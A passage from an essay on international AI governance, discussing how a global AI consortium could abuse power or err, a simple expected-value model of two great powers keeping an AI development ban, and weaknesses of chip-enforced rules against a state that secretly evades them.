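A consortium could abuse its power by charging ruinous prices, spying on its customers or demanding political favours. It could also make mistakes, such as choosing a poor safety method or neglecting a promising kind of AI, and no outside team would be allowed to show that another approach worked better. Other developers can eventually do this in a market or under a ban with an end date. Forethought wants its project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and a permanent monopoly would lock in the decision about who may develop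 frontier AI.

Scher and colleagues proposed the creation of a global project as a condition for relaxing limits on AI development. Finke warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single signatory. If the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the limits in force by staying out.

The ban could remain stable even if the promise of access were broken. Aarne and Petrie estimate what it would take to keep two great powers in an agreement on AI development. Suppose that each values winning a race 1.5 times as highly as the existing balance of power, and that the first to break the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning. If losing is worth nothing, breaking the agreement has an expected value of 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, compared with 1 for staying in. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe lowers the value of breaking it to about 1.01,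 and counting the harm from the catastrophe could easily bring it below 1. Both powers would then keep the ban because they feared the alternative, whether or not Ruritania received the access it was promised.

Technical enforcement adds another danger. If chips enforced only rules that all the major powers had signed, no power could change the rules alone. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could block any correction by refusing to sign it, and would remain the only state free of the restrictions. Agreements that rely on verification are less vulnerable to this, because the other parties can respond to a violation by abandoning the limits themselves. That protects states that can resume development.

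Correcting the consortium would therefore depend on the few states that held the chips, the data centres or parts of the weights. They could replace the management, seize the machines on their territory or start a second project. A tribunal ruling could strengthen Ruritania's case, but these states would have to enforce it. They would probably act if the consortium threatened them too. They would have less reason to act if it overcharged excluded states and shared the profits among its members, because they would receive some of the money.
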